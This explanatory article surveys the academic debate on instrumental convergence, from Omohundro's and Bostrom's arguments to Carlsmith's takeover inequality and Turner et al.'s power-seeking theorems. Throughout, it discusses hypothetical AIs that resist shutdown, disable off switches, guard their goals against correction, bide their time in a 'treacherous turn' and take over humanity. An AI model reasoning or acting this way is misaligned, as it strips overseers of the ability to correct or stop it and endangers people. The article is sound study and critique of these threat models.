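# Instrumental convergence, patience and indifference to human welfare in advanced AI agents

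## What is claimed about advanced AI agents

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different aims would pursue some of the same things as means to those aims, such as their own survival, resources and control over their surroundings. Philosophers and computer scientists developed it in the 2000s and early 2010s while thinking about machines far more capable than people. It is now a standard part of the argument that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, usually through a takeover in which one or more AI systems gain lasting control over humanity.

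The thesis seldom carries that case alone. Many versions of the argument combine these claims:

- Highly capable agents would seek power with almost any goal. Power here means an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals, so money, computers, allies and freedom from interference all add to it. This is the convergence claim.
- Such agents could wait at almost no cost, and so would have no reason to move against people before success was safe. This is the patience claim.
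- They would give human welfare no weight of its own. That differs from wishing people harm: human well-being would matter to the agent only where it happened to affect something else the agent was pursuing. This is the indifference claim.

A person can fit any one of these descriptions without fitting the others. A politician may seek power to help people, and may be in a hurry because an election is coming. A hermit may be indifferent to strangers and want no power over them.

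### Agents and their goals

The claims concern goal-directed agents. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. His definition applies whatever the goal is, and whether the system is built from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, also uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. In this sense, an extremely intelligent agent can use all of its intelligence on something pointless.

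A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because that helps with its other goals. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) contains an early version of the standard example, the paperclip maximiser. This is a superintelligence, meaning a mind that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Paperclips take metal and energy, so the machine has reason to acquire both. It also has reason to keep running, because it can't make paperclips once it has stopped, and to resist anyone who tries to change its goal, because it would then make fewer of them. These are instrumental goals. In Bostrom's story, the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, because well-meaning programmers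 made a mistake when they designed its goal.

An advanced AI agent can seek metal or survival without valuing either for its own sake. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI safety ideas, compares this to air travel, where passengers buy tickets because they want to go somewhere, not because they have a special urge to buy tickets. For the same reason, an agent will drop an instrumental goal when it stops being useful, as a chess program that usually protects its pawns will give one up for checkmate.

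### Expected value and discounting

Plans have uncertain results, so writers on the subject usually model an agent as choosing the plan with the highest expected value. To find the expected value of a plan, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. A plan with a 60% chance of yielding 100 units of whatever the agent values, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 60. In symbols, with U for the function that assigns a value to each outcome and π for a plan, the agent picks

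π* = argmax E[U | π],

which is the plan that makes the expectation of U largest. On Arbital's account, convergence means that for most choices of U the winning plan contains steps such as acquiring resources, even though U makes no mention of resources.

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much an agent values future results. Each step of delay multiplies a result's present value by γ. At γ = 0.9, 100 units due in ten steps are worth 100 × 0.9¹⁰ now, or about 34.9 units. At γ = 0.99, they are worth about 90.4. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient, meaning that it values later results almost as much as earlier ones.

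Now suppose the 100 units are the reward for a takeover, which an agent could attempt today with a 60% chance of success or in ten steps with a 90% chance. Acting today is worth 60 to either agent. Waiting is worth about 31 (90% of 34.9) to the agent with γ = 0.9, which would therefore act at once, and about 81 (90% of 90.4) to the agent with γ = 0.99, which would wait. The two options are equally valuable when γ is roughly 0.96.

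How patient a given γ makes an agent depends on the length of a step. A γ of 0.99 per year describes a fairly patient agent, but with a γ of 0.99 per day, 100 units due in a year are worth less than 3 today. The example also assumes that the agent will still exist and be able to act after ten steps, which is uncertain if its developers may replace it before then.

Omohundro thought that self-improving AI systems would come close to maximising expected value. His example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, using up time and energy without making progress by its own standards, and a system able to rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such a flaw. Bostrom is less sure that this pressure is general. An agent that does not expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and it saves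 the effort of removing them. Expected-value maximisation is therefore an idealisation, and conclusions drawn from it apply to a real system only to the extent that the system approximates it.

### Where the ideas came from

Concern about instrumental convergence predates the term. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, once suggested that a machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build computers for the job.

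In the 2006 draft of a chapter published in 2008 as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against expecting machines to have human motives. He described a map of all possible minds on which humanity fills one tiny circle, and suggested that two AI designs could differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. He also wrote the best-known statement of the indifference claim, which is that the AI neither hates people nor loves them, but has other uses for their atoms.

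In *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, guard their goals against modification, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives and held that they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His thesis is therefore about how such systems would behave by default, and it leaves open how hard the drives would be to counteract.

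Omohundro's favourite example was a chess robot. He told an audience in 2008 that, without careful design, it would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, much like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives a short argument for self-protection: an agent whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it plays none while it is off. Omohundro reported that his nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, but that some adults at his lectures had stood up, red in the face, and screamed.

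Most people now meet these ideas in the form Bostrom gave them. His 2012 paper set out the instrumental convergence thesis alongside the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He returned to both in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He credited Omohundro but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

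Bostrom says little about patience in his 2012 paper, mentioning discounting only in two footnotes, one on investment in technology and the other on expansion into space. The idea of an AI that bides its time is more prominent in his 2014 book, where he describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win.

Many AI researchers know little of this literature. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics, and asked how familiar they were with the term "instrumental convergence". Of these, 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term, which contradicts the detailed figures.) Even so, 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives will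 emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs, so at least some respondents accept a version of the conclusion without knowing much about the theory. Respondents who knew the term better were slightly less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23).

These numbers are rough. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and people interested in safety may have been more willing to answer. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from the fellowship programme where Field did the work.

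### How the claims depend on one another

Seeking power is not harmful in itself. One of Arbital's examples is a superintelligence that aims at a flourishing civilisation full of happy beings. It would want matter and energy as much as a paperclip maximiser does, because more of both would allow a larger civilisation and longer lives. An agent's tendency to protect its final goal could even benefit people. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a superintelligence whose top goal was friendliness would stay friendly, for the same reason that a true friend does not try to become someone who wants to hurt you.

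A power-seeking agent becomes dangerous when it gives no weight to the people in its way. Bostrom's later paper describes a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. To such an agent, humans are physical resources and possibly threats. It might cooperate with them as long as that was the best way to calculate more decimals. If it came to expect more decimals from destroying humanity, it would stop cooperating at once, so its earlier good behaviour would not guarantee human safety.

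The orthogonality thesis concerns which agents are possible, not which ones people will build. Bostrom accepts that designers might, with deliberate effort, build a superintelligence that values human welfare, although he thinks one that only calculates digits of pi would probably be easier to build. The claim that advanced AI will be indifferent to human welfare is a prediction about the systems people will make, so it needs its own evidence. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that an AI wholly indifferent to people would destroy them, because living things contain energy it could use, capturing the sun's output would freeze whatever it left alone, and humanity, if it survived, might build a rival superintelligence. He treats the claim that the AI would be indifferent as a separate step, which he does not defend there.

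The convergence claim also depends on how an agent values time, and it is most plausible for patient agents. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation starts from a final goal that extends some way into the future. An agent that cared only about the next minute would have little reason to survive the hour. Gaining power largely takes effort and resources now and brings benefits later, so a very high discount rate (a low γ) could deter an agent from seeking it, as Bostrom notes in the case of new technology. Milder discounting need not have that effect. Bostrom considers an agent that discounts the future exponentially while the resources within its reach grow more slowly. He concludes that it would still keep expanding, because discounting reduces the present value of the resources spent on a space probe launched in the far future as much as it reduces the present value of the benefits.

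How much an advanced AI agent would lose by waiting depends partly on whether it cares about human welfare. In 2003 Bostrom expected that a superintelligence with advanced technology could eliminate disease, poverty and unnecessary suffering of all kinds. If he was right, every year that such a system waits brings illness and death it could have prevented. An agent that cared about human welfare would count those harms as a reason not to wait. It might still wait if acting sooner risked something worse, but it would count the delay as a significant loss. An indifferent agent would consider only how much it discounts the future and the risk of losing its chance. So anyone who claims that an AI would lose almost nothing by waiting, without counting the harm to humans, has already assumed that the AI is indifferent.

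If an AI loses little by waiting, the case for catastrophe is also harder to make. In a long reply to Soares, a commenter whom others in the discussion address as Paul guessed that keeping the Earth habitable for people would slow an expanding AI by closer to a month than a year. Killing everyone, on his estimate, would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. With so little to gain, an agent patient enough to wait years for a safe takeover would destroy people merely for their resources only if its concern for them were almost exactly zero. Soares thinks it could well be, since in his view getting an AI to care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals.

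Paul put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths nearer to 50% than to 99%. He attributed most of that risk to three causes, each of which he considered more likely than an AI that cares nothing for people and kills them incidentally to use the matter in their bodies. AI systems might be at war with one another, and a lead of a few days could decide who gets the resources. Weaker systems might kill or threaten people in order to win. Systems might also have particular preferences that happen to be bad for humans, including a discount rate too high for them to tolerate delay.

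## The informal argument that most goals lead an agent to seek power

Bostrom claims that several instrumental values (another term for instrumental goals) are convergent, meaning that attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many different final goals and in "a wide range of situations". He infers that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He expects the thesis to apply best to a superintelligence, because more intelligent agents are more likely to notice what would help them.

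Bostrom proposes five goals that most agents would probably pursue as means to their final goals: survival, keeping those final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and resources. He argues for each separately, and some of the arguments are much stronger than others.

### Survival

An agent with a goal for next year has a reason to keep existing until then, even if it places no final value on its own survival. Bostrom expects this reason to apply under a fairly wide range of conditions.

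The best-known illustration is a robot that fetches coffee. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that a robot told only to do this would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere. In an online debate with Yann LeCun and other AI researchers, which *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes, he simplified the example to a toy problem. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching it off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell called it "a simple mathematical observation" that the best policy includes pressing the button.

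Suppose the coffee is worth 1, and let p be the probability that the human switches the agent off before it succeeds. Leaving the human alone has an expected value of 1 − p. Pressing the button has an expected value of 1, which is higher whenever p is above zero.

This result assumes that pressing the button doesn't lower the agent's payoff. If pressing lowers it by c, because it takes time or because the designers gave the agent some concern for the human, then pressing is worth 1 − c, and the agent presses only if p is greater than c. With a 1% risk of interruption, a reduction of 0.02 is enough to protect the human. So Russell's example shows that an agent can resist shutdown without a survival instinct, but the agent in his example values only coffee.

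Russell thought a useful robot could be designed not to resist being switched off. He proposed building machines whose only purpose is to realise human values and that start out uncertain what those values are. Such a robot would expect people to use the off switch to stop it from acting against their values, so it would have a reason to keep the switch working.

Survival may also mean something different for software than for a person. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, suggested that a system could protect itself by making copies and spreading them out, since losing any one copy would then matter less. He expected each copy to still protect itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to its goals than of the other copies'. Bostrom thinks the survival of a particular copy may matter little to such agents, and that the survival of their goals is more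 fundamental.

### Keeping the same goals

A paperclip maximiser has reason to guard its goal because a different goal would lead to fewer paperclips. Omohundro imagines a more extreme change, in which an arsonist persuades a book-loving agent to want to burn books. This argument applies only to final goals. Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to revise its subgoals routinely as it learns.

Both Omohundro and Bostrom list exceptions. An agent might adopt a new final goal so that others will trust it, for example by coming to value keeping its promises for its own sake and letting potential partners verify this. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a harsher version, in which an agent makes itself value retribution, even when retaliating harms it, and reveals this to its enemies to deter them. An agent may also discard a part of its goals that takes up a lot of memory and will probably never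 matter. Some goals are about goals, such as the wish to become a more compassionate agent. People also often knowingly let their goals change. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to value the child for its own sake later, without valuing it that way at the time of the decision.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, object to the argument for keeping goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Proponents of instrumental convergence rely only on means-rationality because they want the thesis to cover agents with almost any final goal. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent that drops a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to a goal it has. While the agent has the goal, it has not yet failed to achieve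 it, and by the time it fails, it no longer has the goal.

This resembles an older idea about practical reason. On the wide-scope interpretation, rationality forbids only the combination of having an end, believing that some means is necessary for it, and not intending the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to avoid this combination: intending the means, ceasing to believe that the means is necessary, or giving up the end. If giving up the end is always permissible, means-rationality alone cannot require an agent to keep it.

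A critic of the paper answered with a simplified version of one of its own examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She doesn't press it. On the view of Southan and colleagues, she is never means-irrational, because on the second day she no longer has the goal. The critic places her mistake at the moment she decides not to press the button, when she still wants a blue wall and knows she must press it to get one. The critic argues that failing to take a necessary means makes someone means-irrational, even if she has stopped caring about the goal by the time it goes unmet.

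The reply is convincing for the maximising agents that Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. Another participant in the discussion wrote out two ways in which an agent could judge the future. Let Vₜ be the values the agent has at time t, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. It could choose the plan that maximises

Σ V₀(sₜ),

which judges every moment by the values it has now, or the plan that maximises

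Σ Vₜ(sₜ),

which judges each moment by the values it will have then. An agent that uses V₀ throughout presses Marian's button, because an unpainted wall counts against a plan whatever the agent will want by that time. An agent that uses Vₜ has no such reason. It would do best to give itself goals that are very easy to satisfy, which makes it an odd thing to build.

In the same discussion, Southan agreed that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and said that the paper does not predict what agents will do. He also found it plausible that people will build AIs that judge the future by their present values. But that forecast depends on how people build AI, and he pointed out that Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion about any likely superintelligence, including one quite unlike today's systems. He seems to be right on this narrower point. An agent's tendency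 to keep its goals follows from how it evaluates plans, although Gallow, using a formal model, also finds some bias towards keeping one's desires.

### Better thinking and better technology

A better algorithm improves everything an agent does afterwards, so Omohundro expected nearly every sufficiently powerful system to try to rewrite itself. A careless rewrite could permanently change its goals, so he also expected such systems to study themselves closely before making changes, and to spell out goals that their programmers had left implicit. He doubted that barriers to self-modification would work for long. A system unwilling to alter its own code might build a second system to do the forbidden computation, or add a layer of software on top of itself and modify that.

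Bostrom is more cautious, noting that thinking better takes time, memory and effort, and that an agent with reliable expert advisers may gain little from it. He mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. New technology has drawbacks too, and its value depends on whose goals it serves. Handloom weavers, for example, may have had good reasons to oppose mechanised looms. Bostrom is confident that cognitive enhancement is useful in at least one special case, in which an agent with fairly unbounded goals has a chance of becoming the first superintelligence and could then shape the future as it liked.

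### Resources

A chess robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and Omohundro adds that it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. He argues more generally that space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, and that an agent has no prior reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

Bostrom argues that a solitary superintelligence would have reason to seek more than a modest amount of resources, even without the desire for status or comfort that often leads people to pursue wealth. With mature technology, it could turn basic resources to almost any purpose. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use matter from elsewhere to build defences, or computers that work out better ways of running the planet. Expansion would also take few resources to start, because a single self-replicating probe could begin colonising a large part of the observable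 universe.

His most surprising case is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. When it has made them, it still can't be certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification. Suppose it is 99.9% sure, and another round of tests would raise this to 99.99%. An expected-value maximiser with no better option will run the tests, then more tests, and will acquire resources for them. A goal that sounds limited can therefore lead to unlimited acquisition. However, Bostrom's argument applies only if acquiring the resources has no relevant drawback for the agent. In this example, the next round of tests adds only 0.0009 of the goal's value, so a drawback equal to 0.001 of that value would outweigh it.

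Bostrom also limits the argument to agents in a favourable position. An agent may not find it worthwhile to gather resources if doing so is difficult or if it faces competitors of similar power. A late starter might find that others have already taken everything within reach. He thinks these strategic considerations could be important qualifications to his examples, and that nobody fully understands them yet.

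In an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares defend a stronger version of the argument. They expect a superintelligence to have many strange preferences, some of which could never be fully satisfied, so it would always gain from having a larger share of the universe. It would therefore want to stop people from building rival superintelligences and would favour plans in which other agents make few decisions that matter. In this way, a desire for resources could become a desire for control over people. They accept that a superintelligence could care deeply about humans, but their warning is about superintelligences that do not care about people at all.

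### Useful, pursued, and pursued to the point of catastrophe

That resources and survival are useful does not yet show that an AI would try to take over the world. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes these claims:

- **Goal Realization:** there are things, such as power, that would make an agent likelier to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
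- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom's thesis contains Goal Realization and an inference from it to Goal Pursuit. Thorstad does not dispute Goal Realization, but he questions the inference. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it. He also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He may sometimes compromise on these values, but he would not abandon them even for a great gain. An agent with several goals can recognise that something would help with one of them and still not pursue it because it conflicts with the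 others.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a much stronger claim than Goal Pursuit because it specifies how much power agents would seek. Most people want some money, but far fewer would badly harm others to get it, and hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity. Anyone who tried would probably fail, but Thorstad thinks most people also find world domination rather unappealing. An experiment in which an AI agent acquired a little more computing power than it needed would therefore support Goal Pursuit without showing that the agent would go on to disempower anyone.

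The bank-robbery example works because Thorstad cares about people and rules. An AI that fitted the indifference claim would care about neither, so his example doesn't refute the prediction of catastrophe. But the prediction would also hold for an AI whose concern for people was too weak to restrain it.

Thorstad criticises an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith argued that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so, and that agents with unintended goals will be much easier to build than agents with the right ones. Some of these agents with unintended goals would seek power over people, eventually disempowering all of humanity. Carlsmith has since called the discussion of instrumental convergence one of the weakest parts of his 2021 report. He still defends a link between planning and power-seeking, but he thinks its strength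 depends on how hard power is to get. For example, most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, but few find it worthwhile to devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company.

### When a takeover would be rational

In 2024 Carlsmith set out the conditions an AI would have to meet to choose a takeover rationally. Some of them concern its abilities as an agent. It must be able to make plans, the plans must drive its behaviour, and it must carry them out consistently. Its search for plans must also be broad enough to include a takeover, which requires knowing enough about the world to see how one might work and what the AI would gain.

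Other conditions concern the content of its goals. Some part of its motivation must aim at outcomes in the world, because power is useful for bringing about outcomes. An AI that cared only about never telling a lie could meet that goal by keeping quiet. The outcomes must also lie far enough ahead for the AI to gain power and use it. Taking over the world won't help a robot that has five minutes to fetch the coffee if the takeover would take longer than that. Carlsmith finds the case for expecting this condition to hold "somewhat hazier" than the case for the others. Companies will want AIs that can make money over the next year, but it does not follow that these AIs will care about the whole future of the universe.

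Finally, the AI's incentives must favour a takeover over everything else it could do. This depends on how much it would value the world after a successful takeover, how much it would dislike the steps along the way, how likely it is to succeed, how bad a failed attempt would be, and how good its best peaceful alternative is. In the simplest case, these fit into one inequality. Let A be the value of success, C the cost of the steps it dislikes, F the value of a failed attempt, B the value of the best peaceful alternative and p the probability of success. An AI that maximises expected value attempts a takeover only if

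p(A − C) + (1 − p)F > B.

Suppose that A is 100, C is 5 and F is 0. If an AI can get 70 units peacefully, a takeover is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 70/95, or about 74%. If it can get only 1 unit peacefully, a chance of just over 1% is enough. If it can get 96, a takeover is not worthwhile even if success is certain. Carlsmith does not assume that an AI's motives would combine so simply. The inequality also applies to a single decision and does not cover whether the AI would do better to wait until p is higher.

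Carlsmith thinks that the classic arguments depend heavily on the assumption that the AI could take over easily, with near-certain success and in many ways. In that case the AI can all but ignore the consequences of failure. Its inhibitions would also do little to stop it, because an AI that refuses to lie can pick one of the many routes that involve no lying. Even a slight preference for the world after a takeover would then be enough to motivate an attempt. With a lower chance of success or fewer routes, whether the AI makes an attempt depends on the details of what it wants. Carlsmith suggests that, at least in some cases, fairly imprecise training against harming or deceiving people might be enough to prevent one.

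### Trade and law as alternatives

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett emphasizes that an AI could pursue its goals peacefully. Instead of trying to take everyone's property by force, it could work within a system of trade, law and compromise, become very rich and buy its paperclips. Even an easy takeover may not be the better option, because the AI may lose more than it gains. Barnett imagines an AI that decides against conquest because it calculates that conquest would leave it one paperclip worse off. He also thinks the common argument that powerful agents have a general incentive to violently take over from anyone with different values proves too much, because if it were right, history would contain far more attempts than it does. He gives himself as an example, since his values differ from those of almost everyone else on Earth and the rest of the world has not violently disempowered him.

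Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, had already treated an AI's decision whether to attack as a comparison of this kind, between the expected value of cooperating and that of an attack that might fail. He suggested that if nobody can build robustly safe AI, people might still reduce the risk by building systems whose demands are easy to satisfy, and by making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI would gain from cooperation and from successful aggression.

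Critics of Barnett can accept this framing and still expect an AI to choose conquest. Human restraint developed among people of roughly similar ability, who can punish one another for theft, but a superintelligence might be too powerful to punish. One of Carlsmith's respondents guessed that peaceful alternatives would be worth almost nothing to AIs capable of takeover. The respondent expected practically no overlap between the AIs' values and human ones, and did not think people would manage to commit themselves to sharing the future with a cooperative AI.

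An AI's incentive to seize power depends heavily on whether its goals can be satiated. Suppose that an AI values resources in direct proportion to their quantity, and that it expects to get a tenth of the universe through trade or all of it through successful conquest. If failure would leave it with nothing and the attempt has no other downsides, conquest has the higher expected value whenever its chance of success is above 10%. An AI that could get everything it wanted from a single star system would have no reason to take that risk.

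Even if AIs obeyed the law, people might not be safe. Another participant in the debate imagined AIs that get politicians to legalise heat pollution, build self-replicating factories across the ocean floor and boil the oceans, killing nearly everyone as a side effect. The example was deliberately extreme, and Barnett would count such an act as violent and unlawful. But he also said it would not be very bad in itself if AIs lawfully outcompeted people and gradually accumulated almost all the wealth. His argument therefore does not reassure people who fear a permanent loss of control, even a peaceful one.

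### What informal argument can establish

Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's case needs an account of what it means for power to promote a goal, or help with it. On a probabilistic account, a step promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more likely. On a fit-based account, promotion depends on how well the step fits the goal. Sharadin concludes that neither account supports a dangerous form of instrumental convergence.

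Bostrom's phrase about increasing the chances suggests the probabilistic account of promotion, which must specify what a step is compared with. Seizing a steelworks might make obtaining 32 paperclips more likely than doing nothing would, but less likely than ordering some wire would. A defender of the thesis could instead drop promotion and compare whole plans by their expected value. The defender would then have to show that the best plan involves seizing power for many goals in realistic situations, which a list of things useful to a chess robot does not show.

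Comparing plans in this way also assumes that the agent chooses the plan that best achieves its goal. Thorstad, citing the philosopher Adam Bales (2025), says it may not be obvious that AI agents are well modelled as having and optimising goals. A system that pursued incompatible things in different settings might have no single goal that more power would serve. Omohundro expected self-improvement to remove such inconsistencies, but this prediction assumes that systems already care enough about consistency to rewrite themselves.

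AI agents could still cause harm even if Bales's doubt is justified. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that chance combinations of training, user requests and infrastructure could make a system act as if it were pursuing resources or survival, even where its purpose does not require it. Researchers could not predict this behaviour by reasoning from final goals, so they would have to look for it in actual systems.

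Fourie describes the behaviour that does follow from a system's purpose using Aristotle's concept of hypothetical necessity, in which something is necessary if a given end is to come about. When people impose an end on an AI system, and it pursues that end over a long period in a particular environment, certain enabling conditions become necessary. The coffee robot and the paperclip maximiser make such conditional claims believable, but they don't show how often the claims' conditions will hold for real systems.

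Claims about "most goals" face a further difficulty, because developers do not pick an AI's goals at random. Carlsmith credits the researcher Ben Garfinkel with a comparison to cars. Most arrangements of car parts do not form a working car, but that is no reason to expect factory-built cars to break down. The comparison is reassuring only if developers can shape an AI's goals about as reliably as car makers build cars, which Carlsmith considers an open empirical question.

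## What the theorems on power-seeking prove

Several researchers have built mathematical models that give exact meanings to phrases like "most goals" and "a wide range of situations", which are otherwise too vague to appear in a proof. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best-known theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to show that a tendency to seek power can arise from the structure of an agent's environment, in response to some AI researchers who had objected that people who expect machines to seek power are imagining them with human instincts.

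### Markov decision processes

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. The model has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent chooses an action. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a state is an arrangement of the player, the ghosts and the pellets, and the actions are the directions the player can move. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

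A reward function R gives each state s a reward, R(s). A policy is a rule that selects an action in every state. The value of a policy from a starting state s₀ is the expected value of

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …,

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the agent visits next. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state, and V*(s, γ) stands for the value of an optimal policy from state s.

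Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed and work out which actions are optimal across many reward functions. Researchers usually start with one reward function and look for its optimal policy. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies as a stand-in for highly intelligent agents.

### What "power" and "most" mean in the theorems

Power, in these theorems, is an average over goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

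The expectation E is taken over a chosen distribution of reward functions, with the agent following the best policy for each one. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't control. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. For example, an agent that receives 1 at every step has a total value of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, but the formula gives 1 in both cases. Power is therefore roughly the reward per step that an agent could expect if it received a random goal after reaching the state.

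"Most reward functions" also has a special meaning. The rewards in any reward function can be reassigned among the states in different ways. One action tends to be optimal over another if, for every reward function, at least as many of the possible reassignments favour the first action as favour the second. The two counts can be equal, although Turner and colleagues also give conditions under which they differ for some reward functions. Every reassignment counts equally, however unlikely developers are to build an agent with those rewards.

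The main results are about keeping options open, and one of them holds for every discount factor γ. Suppose the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with different states in the same pattern. The action with the extra futures then tends to lead to more power. It also tends to be optimal, provided the agent has no other route to the states in question. The patterns must match step by step, which is a hard condition to satisfy.

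A more widely applicable result assumes that γ equals 1, so only the agent's long-run average reward matters. Such an agent tends to finish in the part of the environment that offers more places to stay or cycles to repeat, so it tends not to finish in any one given state. The agent can never leave the shutdown state, so it can avoid finishing there only by never entering it. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while other moves keep thousands of endings within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's real scoring rule.

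Seeking power in this sense can be harmless. A robot crossing a room tends not to smash a vase right away, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options. The definition of power also doesn't guarantee that seeking it is optimal. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which, when γ is 1, one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3. The action that leads to more power is optimal with a probability of only 1/3.

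### A worked example

Suppose an agent has two actions. One shuts it down permanently. The other takes it to a junction, from which it must move to one of three states, A, B or C, and stay there forever. Each state's reward is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, and the agent knows all the rewards before it chooses.

Let D be the reward for shutdown, J the reward at the junction, and M the largest of the rewards at A, B and C. An agent that shuts down collects D at every later step. An agent that goes to the junction collects J once and then M at every step. Leaving out the starting reward, which is the same either way, the values are

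shutdown: γD + γ²D + γ³D + … = γD/(1 − γ)

junction: γJ + γ²M + γ³M + … = γJ + γ²M/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both by (1 − γ)/γ shows that shutdown is better when

D > (1 − γ)J + γM.

As γ nears 1, the condition approaches D > M. Shutdown is then best only if its reward is the largest of four independent draws, which has probability 1/4, so avoiding shutdown is best with probability 3/4. As γ nears 0, the condition approaches D > J. D and J are equally likely to be larger, so the probability that avoiding shutdown is best falls to 1/2. If the rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, this probability is 1/2 + γ/4, which is 0.525 at γ = 0.1 and 0.725 at γ = 0.9.

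Counting reassignments gives the same answer for a very patient agent. If the rewards for the four permanent states are 10, 6, 3 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of these, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18.

In the uniform case, the junction has a power of 3/4 and shutdown has a power of 1/2, whatever γ is. But a very impatient agent has almost no reason to prefer the junction, because the extra power brings reward only after the agent has moved on. Even with 99 permanent states beyond the junction instead of three, the probability that avoiding shutdown is best approaches only 50% as γ nears 0, compared with 99% as γ nears 1.

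The theorem for γ = 1 covers this example, but the theorem for every γ doesn't, because shutdown is one step away while A, B and C are two steps away, so the patterns don't match. Thorstad's summary simplifies by drawing the conclusion about shutdown from the theorem for every γ, which hides how much that conclusion depends on patience. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has studied that dependence in his own theorems.

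The example also draws the reward for shutdown at random, like the other rewards. If a developer set it higher than any other reward, the agent would always shut down. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to choose good reward functions, but think it may be hard to find ones that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

### Resources, imperfect agents and training

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) had already modelled how an agent would use resources. The model divides the universe into regions. The agent uses resources, such as energy or matter, to act in each region, and some actions yield more resources than they use up. The agent's total utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to each region's final state, and it is indifferent to a region whose state does not affect that sum.

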